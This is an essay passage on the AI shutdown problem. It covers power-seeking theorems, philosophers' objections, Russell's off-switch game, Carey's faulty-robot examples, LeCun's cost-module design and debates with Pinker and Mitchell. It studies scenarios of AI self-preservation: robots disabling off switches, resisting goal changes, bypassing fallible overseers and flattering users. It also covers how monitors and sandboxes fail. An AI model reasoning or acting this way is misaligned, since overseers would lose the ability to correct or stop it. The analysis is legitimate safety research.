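Turner didn't withdraw everything. His note recommends a follow-up paper written with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. A procedure is retargetable, roughly, if changing its settings can change what it does. The paper's simplest example has a dial with six positions. The procedure picks option A at position 1 and option B at the other five, so most settings lead to B even though the procedure has no goal. The result doesn't cover a "stubborn" procedure that picks A at every setting, because that procedure isn't retargetable. If engineers can aim a training process at any of a hundred tasks, and 99 of them require the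 machine to keep running, most settings will produce a machine that keeps running.

That is more realistic than random rewards, but it still counts settings without showing which ones engineers choose. On shutdown, this helps Russell more than it hurts him. Companies choose goals that make machines useful, and a machine that is off is not much use, so the goals they pick probably favour staying on even more than random ones do. Designers can also add safeguards, which brings the argument back to k.

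### Objections from philosophers

Philosophers have since asked how much we can conclude about an agent's choices if we know nothing about what it wants. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that Sia will be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping the desires she has, and towards choices that give her more choices later. In an online comment, Gallow explains that the third bias, which seems to support Turner's theorem, can conflict with the first. More plans begin by gaining power, so it is more likely that one of them is best, but such plans also tend to be less predictable, which counts against them. He wrote that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out".

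A small example shows why there is a bias against chance. Suppose Sia can have coffee for certain, tea for certain, or a coin toss between them. Whatever her tastes, the coin toss is never better than both of the certain options. Every option in the hallway example was certain, so the conflict that Gallow describes could not arise there, but a real robot that stays on faces many uncertain outcomes.

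David Thorstad, another philosopher, makes the fullest case against the theorem. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, begins by separating three claims that people tend to run together:

- power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them;
- many agents will therefore pursue power;
- they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity.

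Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without obliterating all their rivals, perhaps because they place at least a modest value on the people who live there. Like LeCun's penalty k, these other concerns will deter an agent only if they outweigh what it stands to gain.

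Thorstad then argues that Turner's results concern avoiding shutdown, which is different from taking over the world. He is right, and this is a serious problem for anyone who uses the theorem to predict a takeover. But it does not undermine Russell's narrower claim that a machine would resist being switched off.

His next objection is stronger. He proposes replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. In the hallway example, replacing "off" with 97 Dreamland states gives 100 final states, only 3 of them tasks. By the same counting argument, the agent would go to Dreamland under 97% of goals. If Turner's side accepts this, the danger is easy to remove, because engineers can build a Dreamland. If they reply that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same,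 they give up the state counting that their argument about shutdown depends on.

This shows that the proportion depends on how the modeller draws the diagram, but it doesn't change the result for the original coffee robot. That robot gets nothing for counting sheep, so 97 ways of doing so are worth as much to it as being off, and it still gains p by preventing either outcome. Russell needed a count of goals for his claim about "any goal whatsoever", but not for the coffee example.

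Thorstad's last objection is that reshuffling an agent's values is a poor way to predict how it will behave. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he is lucky not to be one, because his upbringing was never likely to produce the swapped values. Likewise, a machine trained on a vast amount of human writing may be very unlikely to acquire most of the goals in Turner's count.

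As evidence, Thorstad asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, an example from Russell's book. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because it shows that the system can recognise the right answer when asked, but Russell worried about what a machine does when it is pursuing a goal.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that nearly generalizes Russell's MDP. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it itself. Each choice gives a different probability of shutdown. Thornley proves from six assumptions, most standard in decision theory, that the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when nobody presses it, and will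 reliably try to cause the button to be pressed if it has the opposite preference.

The sixth assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. This sets k to zero in the coffee calculation. So the theorem doesn't rule out LeCun's reply, but his side has to reject this assumption.

Thorstad suggests that agents can have preferences that depend on a request. His dog wants to eat the disgusting thing it has found, but drops it when told to. A robot might similarly prefer fetching coffee until someone asks it to stop. That would stop a robot from ignoring a request, but it wouldn't obviously stop one from preventing the request, like a dog that has learned to run off with its find before its owner can speak.

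### Replies to the philosophers

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He defines power by the range of outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If position B lets an agent bring about everything it could from position A, plus something extra, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose B. Survival is usually like position B, since a living agent can produce roughly the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. If B extends the agent's options in every direction, almost every agent will prefer it and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

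He also proves how limited this is. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so nobody can rank them by power without knowing what the agent wants. The coffee robot has more power when it is on than when it is off, but it has to choose between a world in which someone may switch it off and one in which it has disabled a person who might have held the kitchen door. Tarsney expects convergence to be a better guide to agents that could gain nearly absolute power, because they would have to give up very little. The table above supports this, since retaliation and delay matter less as the robot grows stronger.

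In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin disputes an earlier step. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous conclusions. The coffee robot avoids this difficulty only because Russell stipulated that it maximises expected reward, so that a rise from 0.99 to 1 is enough to make it act, and someone who applies the argument to a real machine can't make that stipulation.

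*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but concedes to Gallow that a direction without a size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". In the coffee example, p being greater than zero gives the direction, but the size depends on q, k, γ and V, and nobody in the 2019 thread had estimated any of them.

### Would the robot protect its goal?

LeCun plans to correct mistakes by changing the robot's objective, but a coffee robot seems to have reason to resist if the new objective is tea. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which *Philosophical Studies* accepted in 2025. They argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because a robot that has dropped the coffee goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Gallow, by contrast, found a bias towards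 keeping one's desires.

A commenter on the LessWrong page for *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* grants that rationality may not require AI systems to protect their goals, but says they may well do so anyway because they might judge all future states by their current values. The commenter considers this likely because people roughly do this, nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't, and current systems already seem to do it a bit.

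Suppose the owners of the daily coffee robot want to switch it to tea from tomorrow, and either drink would be worth 99 over the days to come. If the robot scores the future by its present goal, it loses all 99 by changing, as much as it would lose by being switched off for good. If it scores each day by the goal it will have on that day, it loses nothing and has no reason to resist the change. Both robots reason correctly, but they score the future differently. LeCun's plan of correcting mistakes can work if designers know how to build the second kind, but it may not work if they build the first kind by accident.

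Even the second robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee or tea while it is off. The timing argument therefore supports LeCun's position on modifying a machine but not on shutting one down.

### What the numbers cannot settle

The mathematics shows that a machine can protect itself without a survival instinct, but not that it "necessarily" will if doing so has a drawback.

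Everything else depends on facts about particular machines. The first question is whether a trained system makes anything like the comparison between 0.99 and 1, or merely fetches coffee out of habit. If it does make the comparison, the next question is whether its safeguards cover quiet ways of staying on as well as violent ones, and whether they still hold when a person has already decided to switch it off. A test in which p is 0.01 provides very little evidence about that last case. Experimenters can set p close to 1 by telling a system that shutdown is about to happen, and then count how often it interferes.

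## Two designs for a machine that accepts shutdown

The coffee robot has an exact objective to maximise. LeCun would keep the objective exact but write a better one, with penalties for whatever people don't want. Russell would make the robot uncertain about its objective. Both think a capable machine with a badly chosen objective is dangerous, so on this point they disagree about how to design a safe one.

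### Laws and police for machines

In 2019, LeCun proposed adding safeguard terms to the objective, correcting faults as they appear, including a part that handlers can train, and using specialised AI systems to police the others. He modelled this approach on the law, explaining in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that laws add terms to people's objectives and so create instrumental subgoals, such as not stealing, that help them avoid punishment.

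Someone who refrains from stealing only for fear of prison has no reason to refrain when nobody is looking. The coffee robot protects its off switch by the same kind of reasoning. LeCun answered that engineers can write an aversion to stealing directly into a machine's objective. That works only for the behaviors the engineers think of.

Russell's objection about omitted values applies to an office robot whose designers penalise only injuring people, breaking furniture and touching the off switch. If propping open a fire door saves four seconds per delivery, the robot will do it, because even a small saving is enough when there is no penalty. Russell concluded that machines should be "minimally invasive", leaving alone any part of the world whose value is unclear to them.

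LeCun would add a term for fire doors once somebody noticed the problem, so the objection is serious only if corrections may come too late, as Bengio feared. If a fault costs an office $100 a day and takes 30 days to find and fix, the damage is $3,000. If a million offices use the same robot, the same 30-day delay costs $3 billion. If the harm is irreversible, fixing the fault doesn't help the people already hurt.

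LeCun replies that AI will improve slowly enough for people to keep up. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI is safer to build than jets, given proper safety standards, and that progress is too gradual for a superhuman system to appear suddenly and take control. Gradual progress helps if weak machines show the same faults as strong ones, but people can't tell from a machine too weak to interfere with its off switch that a stronger version will do so.

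Bengio's other objection was that a learned judge of good behaviour tends to be biased. Besides the GANs, he gave the example of actor-critic learning, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. Engineers use the critic's prediction as a baseline rather than as the objective, so if the critic predicts 5 and the actor earns 7, the actor gets credit for the extra 2. A bad critic makes learning slower and noisier, but the actor still learns from the real reward. There may be no such separate measurement to correct a judge of moral behaviour.

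*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which a language model called the Teacher reviewed proposed changes to an AI agent's instructions. The developers logged thirteen automatic rejections and reversals. In six of them, the Teacher had approved a change that then made the agent measurably worse, in one case cutting its score on a set of tests from 88.9% to 33.3%. The log includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often the Teacher was right. LeCun could fairly point out that the system caught and undid these six mistakes. It could do so because the tests were easy to run and a bad change was easy to reverse.

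His policing systems have a similar weakness. Suppose a robot misbehaves in one case in 100, and the system policing it misses one case in 100. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, only one case in 10,000 gets through. But if the two systems were trained in much the same way, they may share blind spots. If the policing system misses half of the robot's mistakes, one case in 200 gets through.

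The argument that an AI would resist shutdown also applies to AI systems built to police other AIs. A machine that exists to stop dangerous AI can't do its job while it is off, and the job is never finished, so LeCun's point about the robot that has delivered its coffee doesn't apply. His best reply is that a policing system can be very simple. A program that cuts the power when it detects unusual network traffic doesn't plan, so it wouldn't try to prevent its own shutdown. It is unclear whether such a simple program could catch a clever AI.

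### LeCun's machine with a fixed cost

LeCun had complained in 2019 that nobody had a design for an autonomous machine. Three years later he published one. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a machine that plans as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to.
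4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which measures the machine's "discomfort", and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor changes the sequence to bring the total down.
6. The machine carries out the first action or two and starts again.

LeCun calls this kind of planning Mode 2. The machine also has a faster Mode 1, in which it reacts out of habit without predicting anything. It can learn these habits by copying its own Mode 2 plans, so if it has planned to avoid the off switch, it could later avoid the switch out of habit.

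The safeguards belong in the cost module, which adds two kinds of term:

$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

Engineers hard-wire the intrinsic costs, $IC_i$. The $TC_j$ come from a trainable critic, which mainly predicts future intrinsic costs. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ and prepares the machine for each task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives two examples of intrinsic cost: damage to the machine and the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints".

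LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, "not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", so that the machine can't drift towards bad behaviour. This answers part of Bengio's objection, because a machine can't retrain a hard-wired cost. But it seems to contradict LeCun's reply to Russell that people could always correct the objective. Perhaps he means that nobody should alter the module while the machine is running, and that engineers would fix mistakes in the next version. He also allows a machine to add a new term to the critic by watching human experts and inferring their goals, which is close to what Russell wants.

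The configurator can also undermine a safeguard that nobody can edit, by lowering its weight. Suppose someone is standing in a doorway. The robot can wait, at a task cost of 3 and no safeguard cost, or push past, at a task cost of 1 and a safeguard cost of 10. If both weights are 1, waiting costs 3 and pushing costs 11, so the robot waits. If the configurator lowers the safeguard's weight to 0.1 so that the robot concentrates on its delivery, pushing costs only 2, and the robot pushes. LeCun could prevent this by fixing the weights on safeguards as well. In 2022 Meta AI listed building and training the configurator among the problems still to be solved.

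The list of intrinsic costs is surprising after what LeCun had told the BBC about robots and human drives, because it includes drives for self-preservation. Some of the costs correspond to "pain", "hunger" and "instinctive fears", and they measure things such as a low battery. These features are sensible, since a robot should not run out of power on the stairs.

Whether LeCun's costs make the robot resist its owner depends on how it scores being off. If every cost is zero or more, a robot that is off has no discomfort, so it does best when someone switches it off, like the taxi whose reward contained only time penalties. But LeCun also allows negative costs, which represent pleasure. A robot that expects more pleasure than pain scores better by staying on, and only a safeguard term would stop it from protecting itself.

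The safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this design could produce a controllable machine only if somebody solves a hard problem in the intrinsic cost module. One difficulty is that some costs are much easier to hard-wire than others. An engineer can easily connect a battery gauge to a cost. LeCun also suggests making people's pain unpleasant to the robot, but no gauge measures pain. The module would have to infer it from the perception module's representation of the world, which changes as the robot learns. A cost that began by responding to pain might later respond to something else, even though nobody had altered the cost itself.

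*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a preprint on raising machines that care for people, addresses a similar problem. It gives conditions under which a machine's learned concern for others survives further learning, including changes in its internal representations. The proof covers only a finite model world, but it suggests that Byrnes's problem may not be hopeless.

### What LeCun says now

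LeCun (2023) called the same architecture "Objective-Driven AI" in his talks. In March 2026 his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to develop world models. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he hopes for systems that "can anticipate the outcome of their own actions, can plan, can reason". He added that this wouldn't happen next year.

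LeCun's current work matters for his debate with Russell because he is trying to make the goal premise true. LeCun and Manyika (2026) explain in *Learning Abstractions* that a system with a world model can take a desired state and work out which interventions will bring it about. In Seoul, LeCun said that future robots should be able to do things they weren't trained to do. His 2019 reply that AI systems can't depart from what they have learned therefore doesn't cover the machines he wants to build, and their safety depends on the safeguards.

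LeCun remains confident, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he attributes the recent incidents with rogue agents to leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test AI. If he is right, the remedy is better containment, which blocks an action without changing the agent's incentive to take it.

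He also said in Seoul that engineers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Yet he told Manyika that fine-tuning covers common questions but always leaves "a long tail" of others, on which the system may produce nonsense. Some of those questions are presumably dangerous. LeCun could answer that this is why he wants to replace language models, but fine-tuning is still a weak defence of the models people use now.

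### Russell's uncertain machine

An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, who share one reward. Before the game starts, chance decides what the person wants. Only the person knows the result, but the machine knows how likely each possibility was. The machine tries to get the person what she wants, and it learns what that is by watching her.

Russell and three colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, applied this to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell a person its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. If the robot is off, the outcome is worth 0.

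Suppose an office robot is considering throwing out a stack of old papers. It believes there is a 0.6 chance that its owner wants them gone, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 chance that she still needs them, in which case throwing them out is worth −10. For now we assume that she always judges correctly.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
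- Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the robot leaves its switch alone. It gains 4 by deferring, because the owner stops it exactly when it would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

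Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait for the owner's decision only because that decision tells it something about what the papers are worth. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, whatever the papers were worth, waiting would be worth only half of the 2 it could expect from acting at once. In Russell's coffee example, the person near the switch is like the lightning, because the robot already knows that coffee is worth 1 and can learn nothing from being switched off.

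### Human error and growing certainty

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the papers are rubbish or not. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10+0.4e\times(-10)=6-10e$$

Deferring is worth more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. If the owner is wrong half the time, deferring is worth 1, so the robot does better by bypassing her.

Whether the robot should defer also depends on its confidence. If it believes with probability c that the action is good, and c is at least one half, then acting is worth 20c − 10 and deferring is worth 10c − 10e. Deferring is therefore better only if e is less than 1 − c, so the robot lets a person overrule it only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

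| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Gain from deferring | Error rate above which the robot bypasses the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The robot's incentive to defer disappears as it becomes certain. At 100% certainty, it is indifferent about deferring to a perfect judge and will bypass anyone else. An assistance game is supposed to make the robot learn what people want, so if the game works, the robot keeps moving down this table towards certainty.

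To defend letting a confident robot ignore its off switch, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so nobody would want him to have an off switch. If a robot's 99% confidence is justified, its owner is better off when it ignores people who are wrong one time in ten. But people most need an off switch when the robot's confidence isn't justified.

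The fixed error rate in this example is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make more mistakes when little is at stake, and that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve. The gain from deferring is then

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here μ is the average value the robot expects, σ² measures its uncertainty, $\dot{\pi}$ measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot defers if it is uncertain enough and the person responds well enough to the action's actual value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error. People also make some errors because they don't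 see what the robot sees, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cover such cases.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because an owner who has to approve everything might as well do the work herself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

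They also mention a limitation that could be more serious. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether she presses the switch. Suppose it could instead disable the switch, read her email to find out for certain whether she needs the papers, and then decide. That would be worth 6, while deferring is worth 6 − 10e. If she ever makes mistakes, the robot does better by disabling the switch first.

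### Carey's faulty robot

Ryan Carey, whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported, asked what happens if a programmer makes a mistake in the robot's model of human values. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. One robot in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

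The faulty robot always takes the risky action, whatever the person recommends. Half the time this is a disaster, so disasters happen in 5% of cases and lower the average value by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Even if every other case brought the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

In this case, an off switch that the robot can ignore makes no difference. The robot is uncertain about what the person wants, as Russell recommends, and it may even learn the answer from her. But its formula rates the risky action as good whatever she wants, so nothing she does will change its decision.

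Carey then tried several repairs:

- If the robot is hard-wired to obey the switch, people can tell it to take the safe action and switch it off if it doesn't. Nine robots in ten then earn 1 and the faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.
- If the faulty robot can find a route on which nobody gets to press the switch, it takes that route and the disasters return.
- If shutting down earns the robot a large reward, every robot shuts down and nobody gets anything useful.
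- If shutting down earns exactly what the robot expects to lose by it, any slight benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

Another proposal was that a robot should follow orders for a trial period and keep following them permanently if it couldn't predict them. Carey points out that a robot unable to distinguish shutting down from some other action could pass the trial by predicting its orders perfectly, then ignore the off switch forever.

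This is the best objection to Russell's design, because an off switch is meant for cases in which something else has gone wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged the problem, listing errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work. The best reply comes from Carey himself, who thinks it feasible to describe, within Russell's framework, a robot that has a small shutdown module simple enough for engineers to verify, and no incentive to remove it. Russell now asks for something similar in his cryptographic stop code. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* also keeps the switch outside what the machine learns.

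But this reply gives up some of the original promise that a machine's uncertainty would make it accept shutdown without a special mechanism. It also brings Russell closer to LeCun, since a hard-wired module that detects a stop command is a safeguard. LeCun needs such a module too, because an intrinsic cost with the wrong sign would do just as much damage in his machine, and if nobody can modify the cost, people will want to be able to switch the machine off.

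### What companies build instead

The remaining objection to assistance games is that nobody has built one on the scale of today's language models. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports an attempt to scale them up to about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, all within one small artificial world similar to the building game Minecraft. A general assistant would need a reasonable starting belief about everything people might want, and a reliable account of how their behaviour reveals it. Carey notes that exact reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable, so engineers would have to use approximations, and these could contain the errors he was worried about.

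Russell's supporters can reply that LeCun's machine doesn't exist on that scale either. Neither man's design describes how companies train the systems people now use.

Engineers first train a large network to predict text. Russell told ERR Novaator that they then train it to answer helpfully and politely, and use reinforcement learning, with feedback from people or another AI, to make it refuse some requests. LeCun gave Manyika a similar account. The model produces many answers, people rate them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make answers like the good ones more likely. For programs and mathematical proofs, a computer can often check the answers instead.

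This resembles LeCun's plan in some ways, since companies correct faults by further training and sometimes use one AI to judge another. But a basic language model has no hard-wired cost function that evaluates its actions in advance, and LeCun says that it doesn't search for the best plan. He adds that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. Because those systems compare options by a score while they are running, they come closer to fitting the goal premise than anything he described to Russell in 2019.

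The training resembles Russell's plan only in that the machine learns from people's judgements. The method does not require the system to stay uncertain about what they want once training ends. Russell told ERR Novaator that chatbots flatter their users because reinforcement learning has taught them to please, even with false answers. Bengio described this kind of failure. People who rate answers tend to prefer those they hoped to hear, and the model learns to exploit that bias. Russell thinks a machine would do better if it were never quite certain of its goal and considered everyone's interests as well as the user's.

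## Debates with Steven Pinker in 2020 and Melanie Mitchell in 2021

Russell also debated two critics who don't run deep learning laboratories. In June 2020 he talked for nearly two hours with Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist who had blamed fears of robot takeover on "alpha-male psychology". In February 2021 he debated Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Both debates were on podcasts, where guests could avoid a question but couldn't simply stop replying, as people could on Facebook.

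### A phone and a bee

Pinker and Russell agreed about a great deal in the Future of Life Institute's transcript, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Neither thought that deep learning alone would produce general intelligence, and Russell said he just smiled when people proposed to get there by making deep learning systems a thousand times bigger. They also agreed that intelligence doesn't determine what a system wants. Pinker credited this idea to David Hume and called the orthogonality thesis a "fancy-schmancy" way of saying it. He used the idea to argue, as LeCun does, that the wish to dominate comes from natural selection and not from intelligence.

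Pinker then stated the shutdown argument himself. He said that a system would have to protect its survival "at all costs", which is stronger than the argument needs, but otherwise Russell could have accepted his wording. Pinker called the argument fallacious and gave two counterexamples:

- His iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run down. Somebody could program a phone to whine and refuse orders as its power fell, he said, but "We wouldn't buy one."
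- A bee that stings loses its barbed stinger and dies, because evolution has programmed it to preserve the colony and not itself.

Russell spoke many more times and never mentioned the phone or the bee. Only Pinker, who rejected the shutdown argument, stated it in this conversation. Russell said that no serious thinker expects AI to have a will to dominate, and he argued at length about badly chosen objectives. He cited Omohundro, but only for the claim that a powerful optimiser will try to acquire computing power and other resources.

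A phone doesn't choose actions by how well they serve an objective, so the goal premise is false for it and the example is no evidence about machines that plan. Pinker's remark about customers is more useful. People already buy phones that remind them to charge and save power when the battery is low, because a dead phone is no use to them. They presumably wouldn't buy one that resisted being switched off, but that protects them only from resistance they can notice before buying.

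The bee is a counterexample to Russell's claim about "any goal whatsoever". Suppose a bee values only what helps the colony, its remaining weeks of foraging are worth 1, and driving off a bear is worth 50. Stinging gives up 1 to gain 50, so the bee stings and dies. Omohundro and Bostrom could accept this, since in their account survival is only a means to a goal. But if a beekeeper were about to swat the bee before it reached the bear, the colony would lose 50 and gain nothing from its death, so a bee that could plan would dodge.

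A machine like the bee would accept destruction when that served its objective, but not necessarily when its owner asked it to. Pinker had shown that Russell's claim was too broad, but not that anyone could rely on an off switch.

### Foolish designers

Pinker's other main objection was that the disaster stories refute themselves. In one, an AI floods a town because its only goal was to control the water level behind a dam. In another, taken from Russell's book, it gives people tumours to find a cure for cancer. Pinker said that for these stories to happen, designers would have to be foolish enough to give a machine a single goal and control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first, and the machine would have to be foolish enough to pursue that goal regardless of everything else. He pointed out that even a car has brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter.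 He quoted Russell's own remark that nobody talks about building bridges "that don't fall down", because that is just called building bridges, and said that AI that avoids such idiocies is likewise "just AI".

Russell replied that whether a machine has one goal or several is "a complete red herring". However many goals it has, together they rank the possible futures from best to worst, and the danger comes from whatever the goals leave out. For example, he said, the colour of the sky isn't on anyone's list of human values because nobody is proposing to make the sky orange with pink stripes, but many people would be upset if somebody did it. He added that an optimiser will typically push the omitted things to extremes if that improves its score on the listed ones.

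Suppose the controller of Pinker's dam has two goals, to keep the village dry and to earn money from electricity. During the day it can hold back any share of the river and release the water in the evening, when power sells for more. Each 1% held back earns an extra $10 a day, and the village stays dry at every setting. The fish downstream die if the controller holds back more than 80%, but neither goal includes protecting them. The controller therefore holds back 100%, which earns $200 a day more than holding back 80% and keeps the village dry, but kills all the fish.

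Russell was right that adding goals doesn't remove the problem, but it does make the remaining omissions less serious, since a dry riverbed is less bad than a flooded village. Pinker would presumably say that engineers should discover the problem with the fish before they let the controller run the whole river, because he wanted them to "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything.

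Russell called this optimistic. He said Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still sold it with a fault in multiplication. (The fault was actually in division.) The Pentium shows that tests can miss rare errors. Three billion random trials without a failure suggest that the true failure rate is below about one in a billion, which would be good enough for most purposes. But testing an off switch on a machine too weak to resist reveals little about whether a stronger machine would resist.

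An hour earlier, Russell had raised a better argument against relying on tests and corrections. While discussing how people's values change, he asked why an agent would begin a process that would change its objectives, since it could then expect to fail at its current ones. By this reasoning, a machine may resist having its objective corrected, an argument nobody had put to LeCun in 2019. But Russell presented it as a philosophical puzzle and didn't return to it when Pinker talked about testing.

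Near the end, Russell retold his exchange with LeCun about Facebook. In his version, LeCun says that Facebook stopped optimising for clicks "because it was the incorrect objective". In the thread, Russell himself had given that reason. He also left out LeCun's reply that people had noticed the bad effects and corrected them, which would have supported Pinker.

Both men made concessions. Pinker said that perhaps he had overestimated the common sense of the AI community. Russell said he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He expected early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or put strong restrictions on further development. LeCun similarly believes that people will correct mistakes as they appear, but Russell thought this would happen only if someone kept pointing out how the machines could fail. Russell also volunteered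 that his own design had a weakness, because a machine that learns what people want might change what they want, and he didn't know which changes would be acceptable.

### Killer gerbils

Pinker also attacked the argument, which he attributed to people who study existential risk, that even an "infinitesimal" chance of extinction justifies any amount of effort because the loss would be almost infinite. By that logic, he said, we should take steps against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. He feared that clever people would waste their time on such things instead of working on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

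A calculation is flawed if someone can change its conclusion just by imagining a larger number. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, which isn't worth much of anyone's time. If somebody then adds 10<sup>30</sup> people who might otherwise live in the future, the same chance amounts to 10<sup>18</sup> expected deaths and outweighs every other problem in the world, even though the danger itself hasn't changed.

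Russell answered that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding toxic killer gerbils, people would be right to ask whether it was a good idea. He was denying that the probability was tiny, because a great many people are trying to build the thing he is worried about. He gave no probability of his own, and "not particularly plausible" could mean 1% or 10%. But even 1% would mean 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, so his argument did not depend on counting future generations.

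Pinker and Russell also drew different lessons from Chernobyl. Pinker thought fear of nuclear power had done more harm than the accident, because countries went on burning fossil fuels. Russell thought the industry had brought this fear on itself by insisting that nothing could go wrong. Both claims could be true, in which case people who warn about AI should be careful not to exaggerate, and companies should not offer reassurance they can't support.

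### Mitchell's claim about intelligence

Pinker and Russell both treat intelligence and goals as separate, but Mitchell denies that anyone can separate them. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell (2019) discusses Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by reducing the human population to zero. She finds the machine incoherent because it is supposed to exceed people in "general wisdom and social skills", which are part of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, yet it lacks common sense that any adult has.

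Mitchell sees human intelligence as a tightly integrated system from which emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be removed. If people ever build a generally intelligent machine, she argues, its objectives will develop along with the rest of its mind, through living in human society. Common sense, values and social judgment will temper how it pursues those objectives, because general intelligence "cannot exist" without these qualities. She acknowledges that she can't prove this.

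If Mitchell is right, Pinker is wrong to argue from Hume that intelligence implies nothing about a system's goals. Her view is also a problem for LeCun, because if people can't simply insert objectives into an intelligent machine, they can't simply insert safeguard terms either. Mitchell doesn't discuss it, but a machine with desires and "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy" would also seem to have more reason to object to being switched off than the coffee robot, which has no sense of self.

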